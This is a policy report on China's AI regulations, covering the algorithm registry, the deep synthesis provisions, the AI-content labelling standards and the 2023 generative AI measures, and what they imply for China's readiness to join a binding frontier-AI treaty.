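# China's domestic AI rules and its readiness for binding international commitments

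## How China makes AI rules, and what a binding international commitment would require

China was the first country to bring detailed, binding rules on common uses of artificial intelligence (AI) into force. Since March 2022, companies there have had to file information with the state about many of the algorithms behind their services. Later rules required safety assessments before a chatbot's release and labels on synthetic content. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of most of these rules. China also has some of the world's strongest AI developers, and a treaty limiting the most capable models would not cover them if China stayed out.

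Views differ on whether China's domestic rules make it more likely to join such a treaty and comply with it. One view is that a government that already registers algorithms and tests models has built much of the regulatory system a treaty would need. Another is that China built this system to police speech, and that it barely addresses the most serious dangers. A third is that the domestic rules matter little either way, because rivalry with the United States and the interests of China's leaders determine what the country signs.

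Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest account of how the rules came about. It gives some support to both of the first two answers. Sheehan describes China's algorithm registry as scaffolding that regulators can reuse in each later rule, and he ranks information control first among the rules' aims.

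### Commitment and readiness

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier risks are the large-scale harms such models could cause, including help with biological or cyber attacks and loss of human control over the models. Content control, by contrast, is state regulation of what people may say or show to the public, including political censorship.

A binding international commitment is an obligation that a state accepts under international law, usually by treaty. Summit declarations and companies' voluntary pledges do not count. China recently accepted a binding commitment on AI. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, voted to ratify the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border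 corruption* (2026). The committee's leadership had reviewed the draft decision two days earlier, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026). China can therefore bind itself on AI, and can do so quickly. But an agreement that founds an organization need not limit what anyone builds, and neither report mentions a duty on developers or their models.

Readiness has three parts: legal power, administrative capacity and political will. An imaginary treaty can illustrate them. It requires each party to stop developers from releasing a model until tests show that it gives no serious help with biological weapons, and to let other parties check compliance. *Legal power* is the state's ability, under its own law, to order the tests and punish developers that skip them. *Administrative capacity* means an agency with the staff, test methods and access to do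 the work. *Political will* is the leaders' willingness to accept the duty and to keep honouring it when that is to their disadvantage. A state can have one part without the others, so evidence about one is weak evidence about another. For example, a regulator may be very good at testing chatbots for forbidden political content while the leadership has no wish to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

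### What each rank of rule can compel

A rule's legal force depends on its rank. Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), passed by the National People's Congress (NPC), laws rank just below the constitution, and only the NPC and its Standing Committee can pass them. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three meetings before voting. Matters that require a law include state sovereignty, crimes and their punishment, penalties that take away personal freedom, and the seizure of private property.

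The administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank next. They either carry out a law or deal with matters within the State Council's constitutional powers. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), these regulations can create any administrative penalty short of detention, so they can provide for confiscating property or closing a business. If a law already sets penalties for the conduct, the regulation has to stay within their range.

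Departmental rules rank lower still, and they make up most of China's binding rules specific to AI. A ministry issues them to carry out a law or a State Council regulation. Without a basis in one of those, a departmental rule may not add to anyone's obligations or expand the ministry's powers. When a subject falls under two or more departments, they must either issue the rule together or ask the State Council to regulate.

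Penalties are the real constraint. Where no law or State Council regulation covers the conduct, a departmental rule can threaten only a warning, public criticism or a fine below a ceiling that the State Council sets. For anything heavier it has to borrow from a law above it. Borrowing can go a long way. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion under three laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, as DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) recounts. (DigiChina is a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.)

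Technical standards fill in the detail of China's AI rules. Under the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), companies must follow mandatory standards, while the state encourages them to adopt recommended ones. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, according to a summary of the law by China Justice Observer, a legal information site. A recommended standard is not binding on its own, but a regulator can give it some force by using it to decide whether to accept a filing.

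Much of Chinese AI policy lies outside these ranks, and its legal force is easy to overestimate. The legislature barred every document below the rank of a rule from creating a penalty, so a framework can guide companies and foreshadow later rules but cannot support a fine by itself. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC published version 3.0 of one such document, its AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2026. The article says the framework extends to AI agents and open-source models and describes it as mandating controls. Drafts are not binding either, including the standard for grading the security risks of AI applications described in China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026).

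To carry out the imaginary treaty, China could prescribe the test and the paperwork in a departmental rule if an existing law supplied the basis. It would need a law or a State Council regulation to shut down a developer that refused, and a law to imprison the developer's managers. Admitting foreign inspectors would probably also require a law, since that touches sovereignty. These requirements would not stop a leadership that wanted the treaty, because the Legislation Law places lawmaking under the Communist Party's leadership. The low rank of today's AI rules therefore limits what China could carry out at once much more than what it could agree to.

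A comprehensive AI law would close much of the gap but has been slow to arrive. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing a draft, and Sheehan thought at the time that a version might appear that year or the next. On 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was still promising to speed up the work, according to the technology news site IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among the bills from the Standing Committee's August session, although a draft revision of the traffic law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. For now the legislature's main contribution is an article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026.

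### Who writes the rules

The CAC is an unusual regulator because it belongs to the Party at least as much as to the state. Its predecessor opened in May 2011 as an office within the State Council's information office, which was the government name for the Party's external propaganda office. In 2014 the Party merged it with the staff office of a new leading group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping, and in 2018 that group became the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The commission's office and the CAC are, in the official phrase, a single institution with two nameplates, and the Party lists it among the bodies directly under its Central Committee. According to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*, the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Central Propaganda Department.

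The CAC's status as a Party entity once made the legal standing of its rules unclear. Departmental rules come from State Council agencies, and the CAC is not formally one, so DigiChina asked in 2022 whether CAC rules were departmental rules at all. The 2023 revision of the Legislation Law eased the difficulty by letting other bodies "prescribed by law" issue them. NPC Observer's *Amendments to China's "Statutory Constitution" of Lawmaking* (2023) gives the State Cryptography Administration, also a Party entity, as an example of such a body, and the CAC probably qualifies on the same reasoning. The CAC still faces little accountability. When DigiChina examined its enforcement procedures, it found no lawsuit against the CAC at the central level and doubted that one was possible. Foreign governments that wanted to verify how the CAC carried out a treaty would have little information to start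 from.

Other ministries contribute expertise and co-sign rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, both co-signed the rules on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis (the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes). The industry ministry also oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank whose engineers have worked closely with the CAC. The Ministry of Science and Technology, whose field is research, signed neither set of rules, but it had a large part in the 2017 national AI plan and the ethics principles that followed. Sheehan expected this ministry to gain influence, and the CAC's lead to become less secure, as regulation moved from online content towards subjects such as frontier research. TC260, a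 cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical tests behind the rules.

The Party leadership stands above them all, but it is less involved in the detail than outsiders often assume. Xi has intervened personally in some fields, such as private tutoring, but Sheehan found no sign that he had done so in the AI rules up to 2023. Xi set the general direction and left others to work out the specifics. In 2018, for instance, he called for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, and others had to decide what that meant.

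### From expert debate to final text

Sheehan describes Chinese AI rulemaking as a funnel with four layers. First, a change in the world creates a problem. Party ideology, and Xi's priorities in particular, define what sort of problem it is. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue over remedies, and the bureaucracy turns some of their ideas into law. In practice, proposals move back and forth between the layers.

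*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) reconstructs in detail the making of the rule on recommendation algorithms, which took about five years. It started with the news app Toutiao, whose founder said in December 2016 that it needed no editor-in-chief. The Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, rebutted him within the month, and over the next year and a half regulators summoned the company's managers and had app stores block downloads of the app for three weeks. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee, which worked under the industry ministry's think tank, held workshops with companies and academics, drafted a self-discipline pledge and wrote technical requirements. At the end of that year the CAC tried two rather crude rules. In December 2020 the Central Committee put recommendation algorithms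 and deepfakes on its five-year list of legal work, which gave the CAC a high-level mandate.

Drafting usually follows the same steps. One of the CAC's bureaus leads the work and may consult more than a hundred outside experts, some of whom write parts of the text. The draft then goes to the agency's other bureaus, to other ministries, and finally to the public for comment. After revision, the ministries see it again, and some of them co-sign the final text.

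Outsiders can change what ends up in the rules. The market regulator co-signed the algorithm rule, and the final version included a new ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, most likely at the regulator's request. Advisers to the drafters told Sheehan that the rule protects delivery workers because a September 2020 magazine exposé had angered the public. The technology company Tencent popularized the phrase "deep synthesis" as a milder substitute for "deepfakes", and the next rule used it in its title. In 2023 the CAC proposed requiring generative AI output to be "true and accurate", a standard no chatbot could reliably meet. After a lively public debate, the final measures were much less restrictive.

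Sheehan bases his account on the texts of the rules, the spread of terms through state media and conversations with people involved, and he acknowledges that most of the drafting happened behind closed doors. His two most detailed case studies also concern services that shape what the public sees, which is the CAC's main area of authority. They show a system that is less centralized than it looks and good at absorbing technical advice. It is less clear whether a rule on dangerous capabilities would develop the same way, and a treaty would have to start much closer to the top leadership.

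### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

China's regulators make departmental rules quickly. The algorithm rule took four months from published draft to signature, and the deep synthesis rule took ten. The generative AI measures took effect on 15 August 2023 (Bird & Bird, *TMT 2023 Annual Review and 2024 Outlook*), about four months after the draft. The Supreme People's Court has also recently issued guidance that applies existing laws to harm done by AI, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*.

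| Date | Instrument | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms | Policy guidance |
| December 2021, in force March 2022 | Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services | Departmental rule |
| March 2022 | Opinions on Strengthening the Ethical Governance of Science and Technology | Party and State Council guidance |
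| November 2022, in force January 2023 | Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services | Departmental rule |
| In force August 2023 | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | Departmental rule |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework, version 1.0 | Guidance |
| March 2025, in force September 2025 | Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content | Regulatory document, with a mandatory standard |
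| October 2025, in force January 2026 | Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law | Law |
| July 2026 | Standard on classifying and grading AI application security | Draft standard |
| September 2026 | Supreme People's Court guidance on civil liability for AI | Judicial guidance |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework, version 3.0 | Guidance |
| November 2026 | Ratification of the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty |

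## The algorithm registry, the deep synthesis rules and content labels

China introduced its AI rules in stages, starting with the services that choose what people see online. The provisions on recommendation algorithms created a registry, and the deep synthesis provisions extended it to companies that generate text, images, audio and video. The labelling measures then required those companies, and the platforms that carry their output, to label synthetic content. The usefulness of these rules to a frontier AI treaty depends on which companies have to report and what they have to disclose.

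### The public opinion trigger

The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) apply to services in mainland China that use algorithms to provide information to users. They use "recommendation" broadly to cover personalized feeds, rankings, search filters, software that generates content, and software that dispatches workers, such as the systems that assign orders to delivery riders.

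Every covered service must tell users that an algorithm is at work and publish the basic principles behind it. It must also let users turn off personalization or the recommendations altogether, and delete the tags it has attached to them. Only services that meet the public opinion trigger, the legal test of having "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", have to register.

The 2022 provisions do not define the phrase, but a 2018 CAC regulation does, which Creemers (2018) translated in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China*. The regulation lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming, information sharing and mini-apps (small programs that run inside a larger app). It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel to express opinions, or that could incite people to take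 part in specific activities.

So the trigger depends on what a service lets the public do, not on the model's size, computing power or potential to help cause harm. A weak chatbot inside a popular forum app would have to register, while a powerful biology model offered to a few laboratories probably would not, unless officials interpreted the catch-all category broadly. Officials have some discretion, since a city-level CAC office or police force can order a security assessment by written notice in circumstances that the 2018 regulation does not specify.

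The assessment gives a good idea of what the CAC meant by security in 2018. A service that meets the test has to assess itself, or hire someone to do so, and send the report to the local CAC office and the police before going online. The report covers checks on users' identities, logs of what they post and when, and measures against unlawful information and "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". It also covers arrangements for helping police and state security investigations. Creemers concluded that the power of online services to destabilize public opinion was a key part of how the Chinese government defined cybersecurity. The 2022 provisions also require services that must register to undergo a security assessment under "relevant State regulations".

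### What companies file and what the public sees

A company registers through an online filing system within 10 working days of launching the service. It gives its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Officials have 30 working days to respond. They must accept a complete file, issue a filing number and publish the entry. Missing material is the only ground for refusal in the article. The company then displays the number on its website or app with a link to the entry. It has 10 working days to report any later change and 20 to cancel the filing if it closes the service.

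Registration therefore comes after launch and is not a licence. Chinese lawyers confirmed this in 2024 to the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise's article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the original registration as relatively easy and largely a formality. The generative AI filing is a separate and much harder procedure that includes tests before release.

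Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, made the most careful early study of the registry. They began with the first thirty public entries, which the CAC released in August 2022 and which included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. An entry was usually a single page with six short answers, and it contained almost nothing of substance. The social media company Weibo, for example, described how it ranks its "hot search" list. Put as a formula, its answer was:

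hot search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

As Sheehan and Du point out, someone who knew nothing about Weibo's algorithm could more or less have guessed this.

Companies tell the CAC more than they tell the public. Screenshots in a user manual from the registry's website show parts of the form that never appear in the public entries. On one page, companies have to name each open-source and self-built data set used to train the model and give its source. They also have to state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. On another page, they upload their security self-assessment as a PDF. The form also has sections titled "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual has no screenshots of them.

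Sheehan and Du found that registration apparently did not give the government direct access to algorithms or their code, contrary to what some observers had assumed. They were less sure about the self-assessment, which could be anything from cursory to comprehensive. They thought it might well cover control of public expression, since some registered algorithms existed to find and remove illegal content. But it could also cover misuse of generative models or adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. The self-assessment PDFs are confidential, so this evidence does not support claims that the registry ignores dangerous capabilities or that it already covers them.

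The rough Western equivalent is the model card, a short document in which developers describe a model's training data, intended uses and performance. Model cards often compare how well a model works for different demographic groups, and anyone can read them. In China the government decides what counts as a risk and does not publish the fuller version of the filing. Bias seems to have been a low priority for the drafters, because they removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from the final provisions.

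It is also doubtful that officials could do much with what they received. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC at a meeting. A single meeting in or before 2022 is weak evidence about an agency that consults many outside experts, and the CAC has had four more years to learn. Sheehan and Du valued the registry mainly as a basis for later demands, since it gave officials a rough overview of the country's influential algorithms. They compared it with China's early internet controls, which many people dismissed as futile but the government tightened until they worked.

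### Deep synthesis: providers, technical supporters and users

The first extension came within a year, with the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which are archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. The provisions are best known for tackling deepfakes, but they also apply to chatbots because their definition of deep synthesis includes question-and-answer dialogue. Bit Wise found that most generative AI models enter the algorithm registry under these provisions.

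The provisions divide duties among three groups. A provider offers the service to users. A technical supporter supplies the technology behind it, as a model developer does when another company builds an app on its model. A user is any person or organization that makes or spreads information with the service. One company can have two of these roles. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once as a provider, for its consumer app and website, and once as a technical supporter, for products it sells to businesses.

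Providers have the longest list of duties. They must verify each user's real identity, for instance by mobile phone number, identity card number or the state's online identity service, and may not let unverified users publish anything. They must review what users put in and what the system produces, by machine or by hand. For this they keep logs and a library of features for recognizing illegal and "negative" content. When they find such content, they must deal with it, report it to the authorities and act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. If someone uses the service to spread false information, the provider must also take steps to refute it.

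Technical supporters share providers' duties concerning the technology itself. Both must keep training data secure, follow privacy law where the data include personal information, and review their algorithms periodically. They must also carry out or commission a security assessment if their tools can generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information, or generate other material that might involve national security, the national image or the public interest. Technical supporters must also file with the registry and cooperate with inspections.

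The filing duty on technical supporters is probably the most useful duty in the provisions for a frontier treaty, because it covers the company that made the model, not just the app's provider. Its scope is uncertain because technical supporters file "with reference to" the rule for providers, which depends on the public opinion trigger. It is unclear from the wording how that trigger applies to a developer that never deals with the public.

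Editing a person's face or voice requires that person's separate consent. The provider and the technical supporter must prompt the user to notify the person and obtain this consent, but the article does not require either company to check that the user did so. Users may not use the service to make or spread illegal content or fake news.

The provisions also introduced the two-part labelling system that China still uses. Providers must attach a mark to all output that does not interfere with its use. They must also add a conspicuous label if the service might confuse or mislead the public. Examples include chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, synthetic voices, face swaps and realistic immersive scenes. Nobody may delete, alter or hide either kind of label. But the provisions did not specify what a label should look like or how to write the hidden mark, so each company could invent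 its own, and platforms could not count on being able to read other companies' marks.

### Visible labels and metadata

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), traces Chinese labelling duties to a 2019 rule on online audio and video. The recommendation algorithm provisions then required platforms that found unlabelled synthetic content to label it before passing it on. The technical detail came only in 2025, with the measures set out in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) and with GB 45438-2025, which OCPL says was China's first mandatory national standard on AI.

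The standard is very specific, according to the translation in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology regulation. A visible label normally has to mention both artificial intelligence and the fact that it generated or synthesized the content, though for text a superscript "AI" is enough. On an image, the label goes at an edge or corner, and the height of its characters must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. A video needs a label of the same relative size in its opening frame, on screen for at least two seconds at normal speed. Audio can have a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". A chatbot can continuously display a notice near its answers or elsewhere in the window.

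The hidden label is a line of metadata, meaning descriptive information stored inside the file. It has five required parts:

- a number for the content's status: 1 if AI generated it, 2 if AI may have done so, 3 if someone suspects it
- the name or code of the service that generated the content
- a unique number that this service gave the item
- the name or code of the platform that last distributed it
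- a unique number that this platform gave the item

Two spare fields can hold security information, such as a digital signature that helps to reveal tampering with the label. Visible labels are compulsory only where the content might mislead people, while the metadata must go into every generated file. TC260 added six practice guides in August 2025, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). They cover metadata for text, image, audio and video files, the security of that metadata, and a framework for detecting synthetic content. The image guide covers formats including JPEG, PNG, HEIC and GIF, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI generated synthetic image content*.

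Some of the system's weaker points come from limiting the burden on platforms. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, defended the design in a February 2026 article, available in English in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Digital watermarks, which are embedded in the picture or sound itself, are more robust than metadata, but Yu wrote that many small and medium-sized sites lack the technical skill to use them. The standard therefore permits watermarks without requiring them. The metadata record only the last platform that carried a file, because a full record, though it would have made tracing easier, would have raised storage and processing costs.

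When someone uploads a file, the platform checks for metadata first, then for a declaration by the user, then for other signs of AI. The result determines what the platform tells viewers.

| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Status in metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that mark the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the user declares the content to be AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
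| No metadata or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | No notice | None |

Sources disagree on how hard a platform must look for traces. OCPL describes platforms as obliged to detect AI content actively, whereas Yu wrote that the system does not make detection mandatory. The wording of the measures supports Yu, because the duty to label suspected content begins only once the platform has detected something. The rules also set no binding standard for how accurate detection must be. A platform could therefore look less carefully and find less to label without clearly breaking any provision.

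Regulators turned a one-sentence labelling duty from January 2023 into a working file format by September 2025, and major internet platforms took part in the trials. OCPL compares the result with the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act and with C2PA, a voluntary labelling scheme that OpenAI and Google have adopted. On paper, China's system goes further in several respects. It is compulsory, sets numerical requirements and names a responsible party at every stage. This is good evidence of administrative capacity, though of a kind better suited to regulating labels than dangerous capabilities. Judging whether a model gives serious help with a biological weapon takes different expertise from measuring the height of a caption.

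### One video, from app to platform

Suppose Lin wants to share a video of her brother singing. She has a photograph of him and a phone app that animates faces. The company behind the app buys its model from a second company.

1. Before Lin installs anything, both companies have assessed the security of their tools, because the tools generate faces, and both file with the algorithm registry. The app store has checked the app's security assessment and filing. It has also asked whether the app offers generative AI and looked at the materials on labelling.
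2. Lin signs up with her phone number, and the app company verifies her identity.
3. She uploads the photograph. The app prompts her to tell her brother and get his separate consent. The company reviews the photograph and the finished video for illegal content, and it stores logs.
4. The app puts a visible label at an edge or corner of the opening frame for at least two seconds. If the video is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the characters must be at least 54 pixels high. The app also writes the metadata: status 1, its own name and a number for the video. The two platform fields repeat the app's details for now.
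5. Lin downloads the file, which keeps both labels. She may ask for a copy without the visible one. The app can agree if its service agreement makes clear that labelling is then her responsibility, and it must keep a log for at least six months. The metadata stay in the file.
6. Lin posts the video on a social platform and has to declare it as AI-generated. The platform reads the metadata, finds status 1 and displays a notice beside the video. It writes its own name and a new number into the platform fields.
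7. A friend downloads the video and posts it on a second platform. That platform goes through the same check and replaces the first platform's details with its own.

If the police later wanted to know who made the video, the metadata would lead them to the app company, and the company's logs and identity checks should lead them to Lin. They could not reconstruct the video's whole route from the file, because it would contain only the second platform's details.

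Metadata is easily lost. OCPL notes that a screenshot, a format conversion or editing software can strip it out. If Lin posted a screen recording instead of the original file and declared it AI-generated, viewers would see "may be AI-generated". If she did not declare it, the platform would have to detect the visible label or some other trace. Otherwise, the video would circulate without a notice. Compliance has been uneven.

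### What the state learns about developers and models

The registry serves as a census of the industry. In April 2025 it listed 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies and was growing by 250 to 300 entries a month, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry*. The public entries are sparse but useful in bulk. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* compiled all the registrations to study which companies build the most generative AI, where they are and what part the state plays. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* analysed the records for deep synthesis and generative AI and concluded that private companies, rather than the state, drive development. A Chinese agency carrying out a treaty would at least start with a list of most of the companies it needed to contact.

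Officials learn much less about the models. They get the type of algorithm, the names and sources of the training data sets, and the company's own assessment of security. The data set lists might be of some use under a treaty. They could show that a developer had trained a model on virus research, though not whether the model could help anyone make a weapon. The provisions' list of what to file and the pages pictured in the user manual don't mention the computing power used in training, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, or protection of the model against theft. The self-assessment or the unpictured pages may cover some of this. The recommendation algorithm provisions also call for a system that grades services by risk. The criteria they name cover influence on public opinion, type of content, number of users, importance of the data and interference with users' behaviour, but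 not what a model can do.

By contrast, the state can find out a lot about users and what they make. Under the deep synthesis provisions and the labelling measures, companies hold users' verified identities, usage logs and a unique number for each generated file, and officials can ask them for data during an inspection.

Regulators could use the same inspection powers to learn more about models. Both the recommendation algorithm provisions and the deep synthesis provisions require companies to give inspectors the necessary technical and data support, and an agency with the right experts might use this to demand test results. But the powers apply to services that are open to users in mainland China. The three instruments do not require a company to disclose that it is training a new model or using one only for its own research, and they do not cover products for customers abroad. OCPL reports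 that ByteDance's overseas video generator, Seedance 2.0, does not have to follow the Chinese labelling rules and leaves out the watermark by default. Companies also have up to 10 working days after launch to file their algorithms, which would be too late for a treaty that required tests before release.

China would probably need a new legal basis to share confidential filings with treaty partners, because the recommendation algorithm provisions forbid people who take part in assessments and inspections from disclosing the trade secrets they learn or illegally passing them on. Without that basis, the partners would see only the one-page public entries, which contain a fraction of what Chinese officials see.

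## The 2023 generative AI measures and the tests before release

Companies register their algorithms after launch, and the form contains little about how a model behaves. China added a pre-launch check for chatbots, image generators and similar services under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures). The check resembles the pre-release testing that a frontier AI treaty might require, but it mainly tests for unacceptable content.

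### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). Comments closed on 10 May, and companies and legal experts also gave their views publicly, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. On 10 July the CAC and six other agencies issued the final text, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Most of the changes to the draft eased the burden on companies.

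| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that meet the public opinion trigger, with no deadline stated |
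| Unacceptable output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no deadline, and report illegal content to the authorities |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such article |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban, but providers may not collect unnecessary personal information |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases where no higher law applies | No fine of its own |

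The accuracy rule was the least realistic part of the draft. A language model generates text from statistical patterns, so its developer cannot guarantee that every sentence is true. The training data rule was also unrealistic, because nobody can verify everything in a data set taken from much of the internet.

The choice of co-signers probably mattered too, because they included the state planning agency and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which both have an interest in a strong AI industry. The final text adds articles encouraging innovation in algorithms and chips, the sharing of computing resources and participation in writing international rules on generative AI. It also calls for "tolerant and cautious" supervision. The agencies negotiated in private, so their influence is inferred from the text and the list of signatures.

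Some of the concessions were smaller than they look. Providers still have to verify users' identities under the deep synthesis provisions. The final text dropped the wording that required a security assessment before launch, but officials kept testing services before release. The political content rules changed little. A ban on content that might upset the economic or social order was removed, but the bans on subversion, separatism and harm to national unity stayed. Regulators mainly relaxed duties that were impossible or expensive to meet, and eased political controls much less.

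### Duties on data, content and users

Providers must uphold the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. In practice, this means keeping prohibited material out of the output, including incitement to subvert the state or split the country, damage to the nation's image, promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and false and harmful information. The provider has the legal responsibility of a content producer, so a company answers for its chatbot's output as if it had produced the text itself, even when a user provoked it.

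Under the measures, training data and base models must come from lawful sources, and training may not infringe intellectual property rights. Using personal information requires the person's consent or another legal ground. When people label data by hand, the company must write clear instructions for them, train them and spot-check their work.

To protect users, the measures require providers to explain who their service is for and what its purpose is, and to take steps to keep minors from becoming addicted to it. Providers must also keep users' inputs and records confidential, respond to requests to see, correct or delete personal information, and run a complaints system. Confidentiality is limited because providers must act against illegal use and report it to the authorities, as under the deep synthesis provisions.

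During an inspection, the provider must explain where its training data came from, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work. Most penalties come from higher laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, the regulator can issue a warning or public criticism or order a correction, and it can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the correction or the case is serious. Suspension goes beyond the penalties a departmental rule can normally create, so the CAC would have a stronger legal basis if it used one of the higher laws.

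A revision of the State Council's general regulation on internet information services may provide a firmer basis. The CAC consulted on the revision for a second time in July 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就〈互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）〉再次公开征求意见* (2026). The draft has a new section on services that use AI.

### What the Interim Measures leave out

The Interim Measures cover services that generate content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The April draft was less clear on this point. Its Chinese wording could be read as covering research and development even without a public service, although it also allowed a narrower reading.

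A company can therefore train a very capable model, use it for its own research and sell access abroad without filing it under the Interim Measures. The exemption makes sense for a rule about public information, since a model the public cannot use has little effect on public opinion. But it would be a serious gap in a frontier treaty, because a developer could lose control of a model, or a thief could steal it, before any public release.

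The boundary is less clear for business products. The Interim Measures count a company as a provider if it offers its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. Industry insiders told Bit Wise in 2024 that officials interpreted "public-facing" fairly broadly and might include some products meant only for businesses. Research models fall more clearly outside the measures. Bit Wise cites a May 2024 estimate that academic institutions had built 60 of China's 305 models, and suggests that the institutions may never have meant to put those models online.

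### From self-assessment to a filing number

A public chatbot normally needs two filings. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual filing" requirement, under which the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial CAC. The Interim Measures barely describe the generative AI filing, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that the filings had begun in practice and formal lawmaking might follow.

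The Guangzhou city government explains the procedure in an undated guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. It runs as follows:

1. The company contacts the provincial CAC office and obtains the filing form.
2. It assesses its own service and assembles the documents. They include a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
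3. It creates test accounts for the officials. Some have the company's additional moderation in place and others do not.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits it again.
5. If it passes, the provincial office sends the case to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. A company that fails here has to repeat the filing.
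6. If the central CAC approves, it issues a filing number and publishes the entry.

The accounts without moderation are the part most relevant to a treaty. A chatbot usually has filters around the model that block some questions and answers, and turning them off lets officials see what the model itself produces. Tests for dangerous capabilities need similar access, because a filter can hide an ability that remains available to anyone who gets around it. Chinese regulators already get this access before release, at least for services that have to file.

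Much less is known about what the officials test. Lawyers with experience of filings told Bit Wise that content security came first, and some said the CAC had outsourced tests to other organizations. Their accounts conflicted on whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded documents. The Guangzhou guide describes provincial tests, but practice may differ elsewhere.

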